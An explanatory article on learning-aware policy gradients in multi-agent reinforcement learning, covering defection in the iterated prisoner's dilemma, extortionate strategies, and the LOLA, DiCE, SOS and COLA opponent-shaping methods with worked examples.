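# Learning-aware policy gradients and cooperation in social dilemmas

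## Why agents that learn separately tend to defect

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, often each from its own rewards. Each agent's rewards usually depend on what the others do. Some of these settings are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all of them are better off if all cooperate. In a shared fishery, for example, each boat earns more by taking more fish, but the stock collapses if every boat does so.

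When agents in a social dilemma each learn for themselves, they commonly end up defecting on one another. Since 2017, researchers have worked on training methods that try to prevent this by making agents learning-aware. A learning-aware agent's training takes into account that its co-players (the other agents in the game) are also learning, and that its own actions affect what they learn. Most of these methods use the policy gradient, the direction in which to change an agent's policy to increase its expected reward. The smallest social dilemma is enough to show how ordinary learning leads to defection.

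### One round, and the scales of payoff

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets -1 and the defector gets 2. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

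Suppose the first player cooperates with a fixed probability p and the second with a fixed probability q. The first player's expected payoff is the sum over the four outcomes:

pq · 1 + p(1 - q) · (-1) + (1 - p)q · 2 + (1 - p)(1 - q) · 0 = 2q - p

The slope of this payoff in p is -1, whatever q is, so an agent that follows the slope lowers p until it reaches zero. The same is true of the other agent, so both end with a payoff of 0, although both could have had 1. The two payoffs add up to p + q, so when an agent cooperates less, its own payoff rises by exactly as much as the total falls. The result is the same for any starting point and any size of learning step.

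Other papers use different payoffs for the same dilemma. Foerster, Chen and colleagues subtract 2 from every payoff in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Press and Dyson use what they call the conventional values for their examples in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012).

| Scale | Both cooperate | Cooperate alone | Defect alone | Both defect | Used by |
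|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/-1/2/0 | 1 | -1 | 2 | 0 | Meulemans and colleagues |
| -1/-3/0/-2 | -1 | -3 | 0 | -2 | Foerster and colleagues |
| 3/0/5/1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Press and Dyson |

What a score means depends on the payoff scale. An average of -1 per round is full mutual cooperation on the -1/-3/0/-2 scale, but on the 1/-1/2/0 scale it is what an agent gets by always cooperating with a defector. Adding 2 to each payoff converts the first scale into the second. No such conversion exists for the 3/0/5/1 scale, which describes a slightly different game with a stronger temptation to exploit, since defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

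### What repetition makes possible

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two players play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and can react to each other's past moves. If they know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, hence none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* states the standard result that mutual defection is then the only equilibrium, and that cooperation becomes feasible when players cannot foresee the length of the game.

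Theorists usually model an open-ended game with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward k rounds ahead is multiplied by γ^k, and an agent's return is the sum of its discounted rewards. One can also read γ as the probability that the game continues for another round.

A player in the IPD could base each move on everything that has happened so far, but most of the theory covers only memory-one policies. A memory-one policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. These outcomes are written CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first, so CD means "I cooperated, the other defected". Two memory-one policies define a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one. Each player's expected return then has an exact formula, so researchers can study learning without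 sampling noise.

The restriction is less limiting than it may seem, because Press and Dyson proved that a player gains nothing from having a longer memory than its co-player when the same game repeats indefinitely. Whatever the longer-memory player does, some shorter-memory policy would have led to the same scores. The proof assumes that the co-player's moves depend only on the recent past. A learning co-player violates this assumption because its current policy depends on everything it has learned from; Foerster and colleagues remark that learning agents in effect have unbounded memory. Remembering a long history can therefore help against a learner, even though it doesn't help against a fixed memory-one policy.

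The best-known memory-one policy is tit-for-tat, which Robert Axelrod's work on the evolution of cooperation made famous. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the co-player's last move, so its four later probabilities are 1, 0, 1, 0. Consider, on the 1/-1/2/0 scale, an agent that faces it. If the agent always cooperates, it earns 1 in every round, for a return of 1/(1 - γ). If it always defects, it earns 2 once and 0 ever after. Cooperating is better when 1/(1 - γ) exceeds 2, that is, when γ exceeds 1/2. Mixed patterns of play do not alter the threshold, because each cooperative move costs 1 now and brings a gift worth 2 in the next round, so it pays exactly when 2γ is more than 1. With γ at 0.96, the value in Foerster and colleagues' experiments, the comparison is 25 against 2. (On the 3/0/5/1 scale the threshold rises to 2/3, since alternating between defection and cooperation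 is a more tempting way to cheat there.)

Once γ is above the threshold, two players who both use tit-for-tat are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, because neither can raise its own return by changing its policy alone. Mutual unconditional defection is also a Nash equilibrium, at any discount factor, because cooperating with a player who always defects only lowers a player's own return. Many other equilibria exist. By the folk theorem of repeated games, if the players are patient enough, nearly any pair of average payoffs can arise in some Nash equilibrium, so long as each player gets at least what it could secure on its own. In the IPD, that minimum is the payoff of mutual defection. Selfish players can thus reach good outcomes without any change to their goals, but the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium a pair of learners will find.

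### What naive learners do

A learning agent does not survey the equilibria. It starts with some policy, usually a random one, and improves it in small steps. Where no exact formula for the return exists, it estimates the direction of each step from play, with the policy gradient:

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Rₜ ]

Here J is the agent's expected return, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that its policy chooses action aₜ in situation sₜ. Rₜ is the sum of discounted rewards from round t to the end of the episode, and E is the average over many episodes. The factor ∇ log π is the change to the policy's parameters that would make the chosen action more probable. The agent plays, observes the rewards that follow each action, and shifts its policy towards the actions that were followed by high rewards.

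If both agents cooperate half of the time in the single-round game, on the 1/-1/2/0 scale, cooperating earns 1 or -1 with equal chance, an average of 0, and defecting earns 2 or 0, an average of 1. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) analyses REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this family, for independent learners. REINFORCE changes the weight of the chosen action in proportion to the reward that follows. The updates after cooperation therefore cancel out on average, while those after defection move the policy towards defection, as expected from the formula 2q - p.

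A naive learner improves its own return as if its co-players' policies were fixed. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners with memory-one policies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), with fifty runs for each variant. By the end of training, the agents averaged -1.98 per round on the -1/-3/0/-2 scale, where permanent mutual defection gives -2. The average was the same whether the agents estimated their gradients from play or computed them exactly, which rules out noisy estimates as the cause. Impatience doesn't explain the defection either, because the discount factor was far above 1/2.

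Larger policies also learn to defect. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained neural networks on Coins, a small grid game in which a player gains 1 for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is the other player's colour. Across 100 replicates, agents that trained on their own rewards converged on taking every coin. The same networks learned to leave each other's coins alone when both received the sum of the two rewards, so they were capable of learning to cooperate. However, summing the rewards gives the agents a shared goal, so they are no longer self-interested, and the resulting cooperators were easy to exploit.

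### Why the gradient leads there

The folk theorem makes this result look odd. If cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, why does following one's own interest not lead to it more often? Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give an answer that fits in two lines of algebra. They consider policies that react only to the co-player's last move. Say the co-player cooperates with probability f after a defection and with probability f + r after a cooperation. The number r is its degree of reciprocity: 1 for tit-for-tat, 0 for anyone who takes no notice of the other's moves. If the agent cooperates in a share x of all rounds, the co-player will in the long run cooperate in a share f + rx. On the 1/-1/2/0 scale the agent's average payoff is then

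2(f + rx) - x = 2f + (2r - 1)x

When r is zero, this reduces to the single-round formula. Cooperating more raises an agent's payoff only if r is above 1/2, or in general above the ratio of the cost of cooperating to the benefit it confers. Few co-players meet that condition at the start of training. A reactive policy whose two probabilities are each drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has a reciprocity above 1/2 in one case out of eight, and the average reciprocity is zero. In Wolfe and Plotkin's calculation for a population with this random start and the same cost-benefit ratio, the gradient lowers both probabilities for every policy.

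The co-players are learning too, which makes this worse. As each agent cooperates less after both defection and cooperation, the others have even less reason to cooperate. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, 2,500 learners with equal learning rates all ended up defecting unconditionally, but the same population recovered when learning rates varied widely. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) also proves that another kind of ordinary learner can converge to a cooperative policy.

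Learning separately does not reward an agent for becoming reciprocal. Against an unconditional defector, tit-for-tat loses 1 on the first move and earns 0 from then on, so a naive learner gets only a small loss from playing it. But if the defector is also a naive learner, facing tit-for-tat (r = 1) makes its gradient favour cooperation, and after enough updates both agents may earn 1 per round. The first agent would then gain more from keeping tit-for-tat than it lost at the start. The policy gradient above leaves out this gain because Rₜ only counts rewards until the end of the episode, and the gain comes in later episodes, after the co-player has changed.

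Meulemans and colleagues attribute the problem to two features of such games. First, the games have infinitely many Nash equilibria, some of them very bad, so agents can converge to an equilibrium and still do poorly. Second, each agent's environment is non-stationary because it includes co-players that change as they learn. An update that helps an agent against its current co-players may hurt it once they have changed. Designers can avoid this by training all agents centrally with shared information, but that usually takes too many resources, and it is impossible when different parties build their agents separately. Co-players' learning can also be an opportunity, because they learn from experience that includes the agent's actions, which gives the agent some influence over how they change. Foerster and colleagues based the first learning-aware method on that influence.

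### How much influence one player can have

Five years earlier, Press and Dyson had shown that a player in the IPD can use a memory-one policy to force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the co-player does. Some of these policies are extortionate. They make the extorter's gain over mutual defection a multiple of the co-player's, yet the co-player's best reply is still to cooperate.

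Take a player on the 1/-1/2/0 scale who cooperates with probability 0.8 after CC, 0.3 after CD, 0.5 after DC and 0 after DD. Write CC, CD, DC and DD also for the shares of rounds that end in each outcome over a long game. The share of rounds in which the player cooperates is CC + CD. It is also 0.8 CC + 0.3 CD + 0.5 DC, because those are the probabilities with which the player cooperates in the next round, and over a long game the two counts must agree. Setting them equal and multiplying by ten gives

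-2 CC - 7 CD + 5 DC = 0

The player's own payoff minus three times the co-player's is 1 - 3 = -2 for CC, -1 - 6 = -7 for CD, 2 + 3 = 5 for DC, and 0 for DD. These are the coefficients in the equation, so the player's average payoff is exactly three times the co-player's, whatever policy the co-player uses.

If the co-player always defects against the extorter, the game settles into mutual defection and both get 0. If it always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 5/7 of the rounds and defects in 2/7. The extorter then averages 5/7 + 4/7 = 9/7, more than it would get from mutual cooperation, and the co-player averages 5/7 - 2/7 = 3/7, which is the most it can get against the extorter.

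A learner can be led to cooperate with an extorter without understanding the extorter's strategy. Suppose a learner that has been defecting cooperates once, which lowers its payoff by 1. The extorter responds by cooperating with probability 0.5, and after each round in which it cooperates alone, it cooperates again with probability 0.3. On average, the learner gets 5/7 of a cooperative move in return, which adds 10/7 to its payoff, for a net gain of 3/7. Its gradient therefore points away from defection from the first step. Press and Dyson tested the full learning path numerically on the 3/0/5/1 scale, with an extortion factor of 5 (the example above used 3). In all ten runs they plotted, a co-player that followed its own gradient ended at full cooperation, with about 3.94 for the extorter and 1.59 for itself. They tried many more runs and none got stuck, but they had no proof that the co-player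 always reaches full cooperation.

Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with the factor set to 1, so that both players earn the same. The factor has no upper bound, but as it grows, the most that a cooperating co-player can earn falls towards the payoff of mutual defection, leaving it less reason to cooperate. A player can also hold the co-player's score at any chosen level between the payoffs of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson point out that by slowly changing that level in response to what the co-player does, a player could present a learner with almost any set of incentives and so guide what it learns. Steering a co-player's learning in this way is shaping, though they use a different name for it.

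Extortion depends on the extorter keeping its policy fixed while the co-player adapts. If the co-player realises the extorter might change its policy, the game becomes an ultimatum: the co-player can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope of a better offer. People do not always refuse. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which an extortionate program earned more from its human co-players than a generous one did, provided that play went on long enough and the people knew they faced a computer. When two extorters play each other and each holds its own payoff at three times the other's, the only payoffs that satisfy both are 0 and 0, the same as for two players who always defect.

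## Differentiating through the co-player's next update

In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, both agents keep learning, whereas an extorter holds its policy fixed. Each agent adds a term to its gradient for the effect of its own policy on the co-player's next update. If the agents become reciprocal, they learn to do so by following this gradient, not from a built-in strategy such as tit-for-tat.

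### From the naive gradient to the LOLA gradient

Let θ₁ stand for the parameters of the agent's policy and θ₂ for those of the co-player's. Their expected returns, J₁ and J₂, each depend on both policies. Write ∇₁ for the gradient with respect to θ₁ and ∇₂ for the gradient with respect to θ₂. A naive learner with step size δ makes the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁J₁(θ₁, θ₂)

and treats θ₂ as a constant. If the co-player is a naive learner too, with step size η, it is about to change its own parameters by

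Δθ₂ = η ∇₂J₂(θ₁, θ₂)

This step depends on θ₁, because the co-player's return depends on how the agent plays. A LOLA agent therefore tries to increase the return that it will get after the step, J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step this is approximately

J₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂J₁(θ₁, θ₂)

that is, the present return plus the co-player's change multiplied by what that change is worth to the agent. Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives

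∇₁J₁ + η (∇₁∇₂J₁) ∇₂J₂ + η (∇₁∇₂J₂) ∇₂J₁

The terms are, in order, the naive gradient, an anticipation term and a shaping term. The last two names follow Hutter (2021), *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*. The anticipation term corrects the agent's gradient to account for the co-player's policy after its update, as if the agent had no influence on that update. In the shaping term, ∇₁∇₂J₂ measures how a change in the agent's policy would alter the co-player's gradient, and ∇₂J₁ measures how much the agent gains from each change in the co-player's policy. Their product points towards policies that make the co-player learn what is good for the agent.

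Foerster and colleagues used only the naive gradient and the shaping term. They dropped the anticipation term to focus on shaping, and left the effect of anticipation to later work.

Zhang and Lesser had already used the anticipation term alone in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* (2010). Each player computes its gradient against the strategy it forecasts for the other player, instead of the other's current strategy. They wanted learning to converge, because under plain gradient ascent in two-player, two-action games, average payoffs approach those of a Nash equilibrium but the strategies themselves may cycle forever. They proved that strategies in these games converge to a Nash equilibrium if one player forecasts a short way ahead and the other uses either the same method or plain gradient ascent. This convergence doesn't produce cooperation in the single-round prisoner's dilemma,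 where the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Each forecasting player also treats its forecast as fixed, so its gradient leaves out any influence it has on the other's learning.

### A worked example

Consider long-run average payoffs on the 1/-1/2/0 scale. The co-player cooperates with probability q in every round, whatever the agent does, and learns by adjusting q, which starts at 0.5. The agent cooperates with probability 0.5 after the co-player defects and 0.5 + r after it cooperates, and its degree of reciprocity r starts at zero. Over a long game the agent cooperates in a share 0.5 + rq of the rounds, which gives the two payoffs

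agent: 2q - (0.5 + rq) = q(2 - r) - 0.5

co-player: 2(0.5 + rq) - q = 1 + (2r - 1)q

The naive gradient with respect to r is -q, which is -0.5 at the start. A more reciprocal agent cooperates more often, but it gains nothing from doing so if q stays fixed.

The co-player's gradient in q is 2r - 1. After one step of size η it will cooperate with probability 0.5 + η(2r - 1), and the agent's payoff will then be

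[0.5 + η(2r - 1)](2 - r) - 0.5

At r = 0 the slope of this expression in r is -0.5 + 5η, so the agent learns to reciprocate once η exceeds 0.1. Shaping contributes 4η of the slope because a small increase in r raises the co-player's gradient by twice as much, and the agent gains 2 for each unit increase in q. Anticipation contributes the remaining η because the co-player is about to cooperate less, so the agent will have fewer cooperative moves to reciprocate and will lose less payoff by reciprocating.

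| Terms in the agent's gradient | Slope in r at the start | When reciprocity increases |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | -0.5 | Never |
| Naive and anticipation (Zhang and Lesser) | -0.5 + η | Never |
| Naive and shaping (Foerster and colleagues) | -0.5 + 4η | η above 0.125 |
| All three | -0.5 + 5η | η above 0.1 |

Anticipation alone is never enough here. Its slope would reach zero at η = 0.5, but a step of that size already reduces the forecast q to zero. Reciprocity then has no effect on the agent's payoff, because there is no cooperation to return.

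Suppose η is 0.2 and the agent raises r from 0 to 0.1. Its payoff against the present co-player drops from 0.5 to 0.45. But the co-player's next step takes q to 0.34 instead of 0.3, and the agent's payoff after that step is 0.146 instead of 0.1. The co-player still moves towards defection, but more slowly. To make it move towards cooperation, the agent needs r above 0.5. It can't reach that while it cooperates half the time after a defection, because its probability of cooperating after cooperation would have to exceed 1. The same gradient removes this obstacle by making the agent less forgiving. The co-player's gradient, 2r - 1, doesn't depend on how often the agent cooperates after a defection, so only the naive gradient of -1 acts on that parameter. As r rises and forgiveness falls, the agent moves towards tit-for-tat.

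The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.125 are specific to this example, in which the co-player's parameter is a probability. Experiments on the full IPD show a similar dependence on η. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher et al., 2022) compared several look-ahead methods on memory-one policies, with the log-odds of cooperating as parameters. At low assumed step sizes (the paper plots 0.03), every method ended in mutual defection.

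The shaping term vanishes if neither policy can react to past moves. In the single-round game, the slope of the co-player's payoff is -1 whatever the agent does, so a LOLA agent cannot influence what the co-player learns, and it learns to defect just as a naive one does. Policies that can learn to react are enough, even if they don't react at the start. In the example above, r begins at zero and the shaping term already affects the agent's update. Reacting to something other than past moves can also be enough. Hutter let two agents in a single-round prisoner's dilemma predict each other's move and respond to the prediction. Agents with a LOLA gradient then reliably learned to cooperate, while plain gradient learners always ended up defecting.

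### What two LOLA agents learned

Foerster and colleagues first tested LOLA with exact gradients, computing every first and second derivative from the formula for the expected return. They used the same set-up in which pairs of naive learners had averaged -1.98 per round, again with 50 runs. The LOLA agents finished with an average of -1.06 on the -1/-3/0/-2 scale, with a standard deviation of 0.19. On the 1/-1/2/0 scale, the averages are 0.94 for the LOLA agents and 0.02 for the naive learners, so the LOLA agents got nearly all of the gain from cooperation and the naive learners got almost none.

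Most of the LOLA agents had learned something close to tit-for-tat. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions, this surprised the researchers. They reported tit-for-tat play in 81% of cases for LOLA and 20.8% for naive learning. The 20.8% must include agents whose policies resembled tit-for-tat but did not lead to cooperation, because if a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated through tit-for-tat, the average payoff across all naive pairs would have been about -1.8.

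*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 300 runs and compared LOLA with Zhang and Lesser's look-ahead method. The look-ahead agents mostly defected, while the LOLA agents mostly played tit-for-tat. The two gradients differ only by the shaping term, so this is good evidence that shaping produces the cooperation. The paper's version of LOLA also included the anticipation term that the original had dropped, so the result doesn't depend on omitting it.

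Mixed pairs show who gains from the method. In a further experiment with exact gradients, Foerster and colleagues obtained these averages per round on the -1/-3/0/-2 scale:

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | -1.99 | -1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | -1.28 | -1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | -1.04 | -1.04 |

An agent did better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever rule its co-player used. A naive learner also gained from meeting a LOLA agent, but it got the smaller share, somewhat like the victim of an extorter. LOLA did best against itself, which is odd because its derivation assumes a naive co-player. The reason is probably that a second LOLA agent also becomes reciprocal, which gives the first a direct incentive to cooperate. LOLA also had the highest average return in a tournament against other learning algorithms, though the section on checking claims of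 cooperation discusses how much such a tournament can establish.

### Estimating the shaping term from play

Without an exact formula for the return, an agent has to estimate the shaping term from sampled episodes. The difficult part is ∇₁∇₂J₂. Write ρₜ for the co-player's reward in round t. Let G₁ₜ be the sum of ∇₁ log π₁ over the agent's actions up to that round, and G₂ₜ the corresponding sum of ∇₂ log π₂ for the co-player. Foerster and colleagues derived

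∇₁∇₂J₂ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ρₜ G₁ₜ G₂ₜᵀ ]

The result is a table of numbers with one entry for every pair of parameters, one from each policy. The worked example has a single entry, for r and q, which is positive because the co-player's rewards tend to be high after it cooperates and the agent reciprocates. The formula is exact on average and requires only that the two agents draw their actions independently.

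The estimate is noisy on any finite sample because each G adds up terms from all the rounds so far, and the formula multiplies two such sums. Foerster and colleagues used a batch of 4,000 episodes for each update. With sampled gradients, pairs of LOLA agents in the IPD averaged -1.17 per round, with a standard deviation of 0.34 over 50 runs. Cooperation was still common but less dependable than with exact gradients.

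Automatic differentiation can't replace the special formula if the policy gradient is programmed in the usual way. An agent could simulate the co-player's policy-gradient step and differentiate the result with a deep-learning library, but the shaping term would come out as zero. The usual program multiplies each ∇₂ log π₂ by a sampled return, which it stores as a plain number. The return depends on the agent's policy, because a different policy would have led to different episodes, but the stored number is a constant with respect to θ₁. The library therefore treats the co-player's step as independent of the agent's policy.

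Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, solved this with an objective that one can differentiate any number of times. They multiply each reward by a factor

exp(τ - ⊥(τ))

where τ is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the actions, by both players, that could have influenced the reward. The symbol ⊥ tells the library to treat what follows as a constant when it differentiates. The two parts of the exponent are equal, so the factor always has the value 1 and leaves the reward unchanged. Its derivative is the factor itself times the gradient of τ, which is exactly the term that accounts for the effect of the policies on which episodes occur. Because the factor reappears in its own derivative, a second or third differentiation also yields the right terms. In a small example where the true second derivative is -4, the older method gives -2 and DiCE gives the correct value.

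LOLA with this estimator proceeds as follows:

1. The agent makes a copy of the co-player's parameters.
2. It simulates a batch of episodes against the copy and updates the copy by a policy-gradient step on the co-player's return. It can repeat this several times.
3. It simulates another batch against the updated copy.
4. It differentiates its own return from that last batch with respect to θ₁, back through all the updates to the copy, and changes its policy accordingly.

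The original derivation was limited to one co-player step, whereas this procedure can look several steps ahead. Looking too many steps ahead can destroy cooperation, and the section on training partners explains why. In the IPD, with 150 rounds per episode and batches of 64, the original LOLA did not learn stably, but LOLA with DiCE reached high joint returns. These batches were over 60 times smaller than those of the first experiments. The comparison is based on five runs. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) also notes that the supporting experiments used tabular policies, which have a separate parameter for each situation, so they give no evidence about neural networks.

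DiCE's estimates are correct on average but can still be noisy. With 100,000 samples, the estimated first derivatives in the IPD had a correlation of 0.999 with the true ones, and the second derivatives 0.97. Accuracy depended heavily on a baseline, a typical return subtracted from the sampled return to reduce noise. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) points out that the original estimator has no such baseline for the higher derivatives, which shaping needs.

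### Fitting a model of the co-player

All of these versions use the co-player's actual parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that only observes what the co-player does. It looks for the parameters that make the observed actions most probable,

θ̂₂ = argmax Σₜ log π(a₂ₜ | sₜ; θ₂)

and uses θ̂₂ in place of θ₂ in the LOLA gradient. Because the co-player keeps changing, the agent keeps refitting the model to the most recent episodes.

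They tested this on Coins, the grid game from the previous section, with recurrent neural networks and ten training runs. Naive learners again took coins of either colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were of their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% when they relied on fitted models. A coin adds 1 to the joint score if its colour matches the collector's and subtracts 1 otherwise, so the joint score per coin is about 0.6 with parameter access and 0.2 with fitted models, compared with 1 for full cooperation and 0 for indiscriminate collecting. LOLA agents with fitted models therefore earned about a third of the joint score per coin that they earned with parameter access.

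Inferring a co-player's neural network weights from its behaviour is difficult partly because many different weights produce the same behaviour, so no amount of observation reveals the true ones. Using a fitted model of the co-player also adds noise and bias to an already noisy gradient.

### What the method takes for granted

To compute its gradient, a LOLA agent needs:

- the co-player's parameters, or a model fitted to its actions
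- the co-player's payoffs, since these determine which way it will step
- the co-player's learning rule, which LOLA assumes to be one step of naive gradient ascent
- the size of that step.

A developer who trains both agents has all of this information, but an agent that meets a stranger's system usually has none of it. Fitting a model to the co-player's behavior only provides an estimate of its parameters. The sampled formula also contains the co-player's reward in every round, which the agent can't learn from the co-player's actions. According to *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), LOLA's closest successors still need the co-player's payoffs and learning rule, along with its parameters or a fitted model.

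The general idea can work with learning rules other than gradient ascent. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies the same derivation to a co-player that updates its beliefs about the agent rather than its own policy parameters. But the agent must know how the update works to differentiate through it. LOLA also assumes that policies change only between episodes. Foerster and colleagues give the example of a fleet of self-driving cars whose makers periodically retrain the policy on collected data and redeploy it.

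The assumed step size, η, is the most flexible of these inputs. Hutter remarks that it need not match the co-player's real one. A value near zero gives the naive gradient, and a value far above the real step amounts to looking several updates ahead. In the DiCE experiments, the look-ahead step was 1 while the agents' own learning rate was 0.3. In practice, η therefore serves more to set how much weight the agent gives to its influence than to estimate the co-player's real step. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists among LOLA's main weaknesses that it counts only the immediate effect on the co-player's next update. A larger η partly makes up for this. With a small η, the agent's update includes too little of the later gain from reciprocity to outweigh what the agent gives up for it.

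Even the immediate effect comes one update later than in the derivation. When both agents update at the same time, the co-player computes its step from the agent's old policy. In the worked example, q still falls to 0.3 when the agent raises r to 0.1, because the co-player computed its gradient at r = 0. As Letcher and colleagues point out, the new policy does not affect the co-player until the update after that.

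A LOLA agent treats every co-player as naive, even one that is itself learning-aware, so two LOLA agents training together each predict the other's update wrongly. To test whether a better prediction would help, Foerster and colleagues trained a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its co-player uses ordinary LOLA. Against an ordinary LOLA agent, where this assumption is true, the second-order agent averaged -1.17 and its co-player -1.14, both worse than the -1.04 that two ordinary LOLA agents get. Treating a LOLA co-player as naive therefore did no visible harm in the IPD, but it may in other games, and several later methods try to correct this false assumption. The comparison covers only co-players that follow gradients, and Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary that searched more widely could exploit a LOLA agent.

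## Making the update stable, consistent and less dependent on inside information

LOLA learned to cooperate in an easy setting, a two-player game in which each policy had five parameters and each agent knew the other's parameters. Outside that setting, its update has several faults. It can drive agents away from a good equilibrium, it assumes the co-player is a naive learner even when the co-player is also shaping its opponent's learning, and its outcome can change when the same policies are parameterized differently. It also needs the co-player's parameters and must differentiate through the co-player's updates, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. Later methods each fix one or more of these faults.

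### Staying at an equilibrium

Letcher and colleagues demonstrated the instability with a game they call tandem. Two riders who face in opposite directions share a bicycle and pedal with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. Their payoffs are

first rider: 2x - (x + y)²

second rider: 2y - (x + y)²

Each rider prefers to pedal forwards, but both lose when their forces don't cancel. Let s = x + y. Each rider's naive gradient is 2 - 2s, so naive learners settle wherever s = 1, where their payoffs sum to zero.

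LOLA's anticipation term in this game is -2η(2 - 2s), and its shaping term is 4ηs. At s = 1 the naive gradient and the anticipation term vanish, but the shaping term is still 4η, because a rider who pushes harder lowers the other's gradient and gains if the other then eases off. Both riders follow this term, so both push harder and neither eases off. With η = 0.1 they come to rest at s = 4/3, where their payoffs add up to -8/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant, and over 300 training runs they measured an average loss of 4/9 per rider, matching the formula. A smaller η brings s closer to 1 but slows learning, and in the IPD a small η also removes the cooperation.

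Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), their repair, multiplies the shaping term by a factor p:

∇₁J₁ + η (∇₁∇₂J₁) ∇₂J₂ + p η (∇₁∇₂J₂) ∇₂J₁

With p = 1 this is LOLA with the anticipation term, and with p = 0 it is Zhang and Lesser's look-ahead update. The algorithm recomputes p at every step and makes it as large as two rules allow:

- If the shaping term points against the look-ahead update, p shrinks until shaping cancels no more than a fixed share of that update.
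- If the naive gradients of all players together have a length below some threshold, p cannot exceed the square of that length, so shaping fades out near an equilibrium.

Suppose the riders are at s = 1.2 with η = 0.1. The look-ahead update is -0.32, which points back towards the equilibrium at s = 1, and the shaping term is 0.48. LOLA adds the two and moves each rider forwards by 0.16 times the step size, further from the equilibrium. If SOS allows the shaping term to cancel at most half of the look-ahead update, it multiplies the shaping term by p = 1/3. The sum is then -0.16, so the riders move back towards s = 1. In another 300 runs, SOS always got back to s = 1, even from the points where LOLA stops.

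The convergence guarantee concerns stable fixed points. These are pairs of policies at which every naive gradient is zero and around which the naive gradients, taken together, do not point outwards. Letcher and colleagues preferred this notion to the Nash equilibrium because some Nash equilibria are poor targets for learning. If both players receive -xy, for instance, neither can gain alone from x = y = 0, yet together they can gain without limit by moving in opposite directions. They proved that SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps, provided that the game's matrix of second derivatives is invertible there. They also proved that SOS with small steps can only converge to points where the naive gradients are zero, and that from a random start it almost surely avoids nearby saddle points. (The tandem game does not meet the invertibility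 condition, because its equilibria form a line, so its evidence for convergence is the experiment.)

Such a guarantee applies to bad equilibria as well as good ones. Even in the tandem game, the riders' joint payoff is highest at s = 1/2, not at the equilibrium SOS preserves. The risk is greater in a social dilemma, because SOS fades the shaping term near mutual defection, where it may be the only part of the gradient that leads away from defection. Letcher and colleagues set the threshold for fading to only 0.1 in the IPD to avoid such poor equilibria.

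In 300 IPD runs, SOS agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, and their policies and payoffs were almost identical to LOLA's, so the repair neither harmed nor improved cooperation in that game. Consensus optimisation and symplectic gradient adjustment, two other methods designed for stability, mostly defected, which shows that stability without shaping is not enough for cooperation. SOS also needs as much inside information as LOLA, and more coordination, because p depends on both players' gradients. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024), a later paper in the same line, still assumes access to the co-player's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients.

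### Predicting a co-player that is also shaping

Each rider in the tandem game expects the other to be naive and to ease off. Researchers had suspected that this mistaken expectation caused the arrogance, and Willi and colleagues tested the idea. Their starting point was higher-order LOLA, which continues from the second-order agent of the previous section: a third-order agent assumes a second-order co-player, and so on. If the updates settle down as the order rises, both agents end up predicting each other correctly. Writing f₁ and f₂ for the two updates, this means that

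f₁ = η ∇₁J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)

f₂ = η ∇₂J₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

for every pair of policies. Willi and colleagues call such updates consistent.

Computing successive orders of LOLA often fails to reach a consistent pair. In the tandem game with η = 1, the update of order n is 2ⁿ⁺² - 2(1 + s), which grows without limit as n increases. COLA (Consistent LOLA) looks for a consistent pair directly. It trains two neural networks to compute f₁ and f₂ from both players' parameters. Training draws random pairs of policies and reduces the difference between the two sides of each equation. The trained networks then serve as the update rules for a pair of agents. COLA needs no derivatives beyond the second, whereas each further order of LOLA requires derivatives one order higher.

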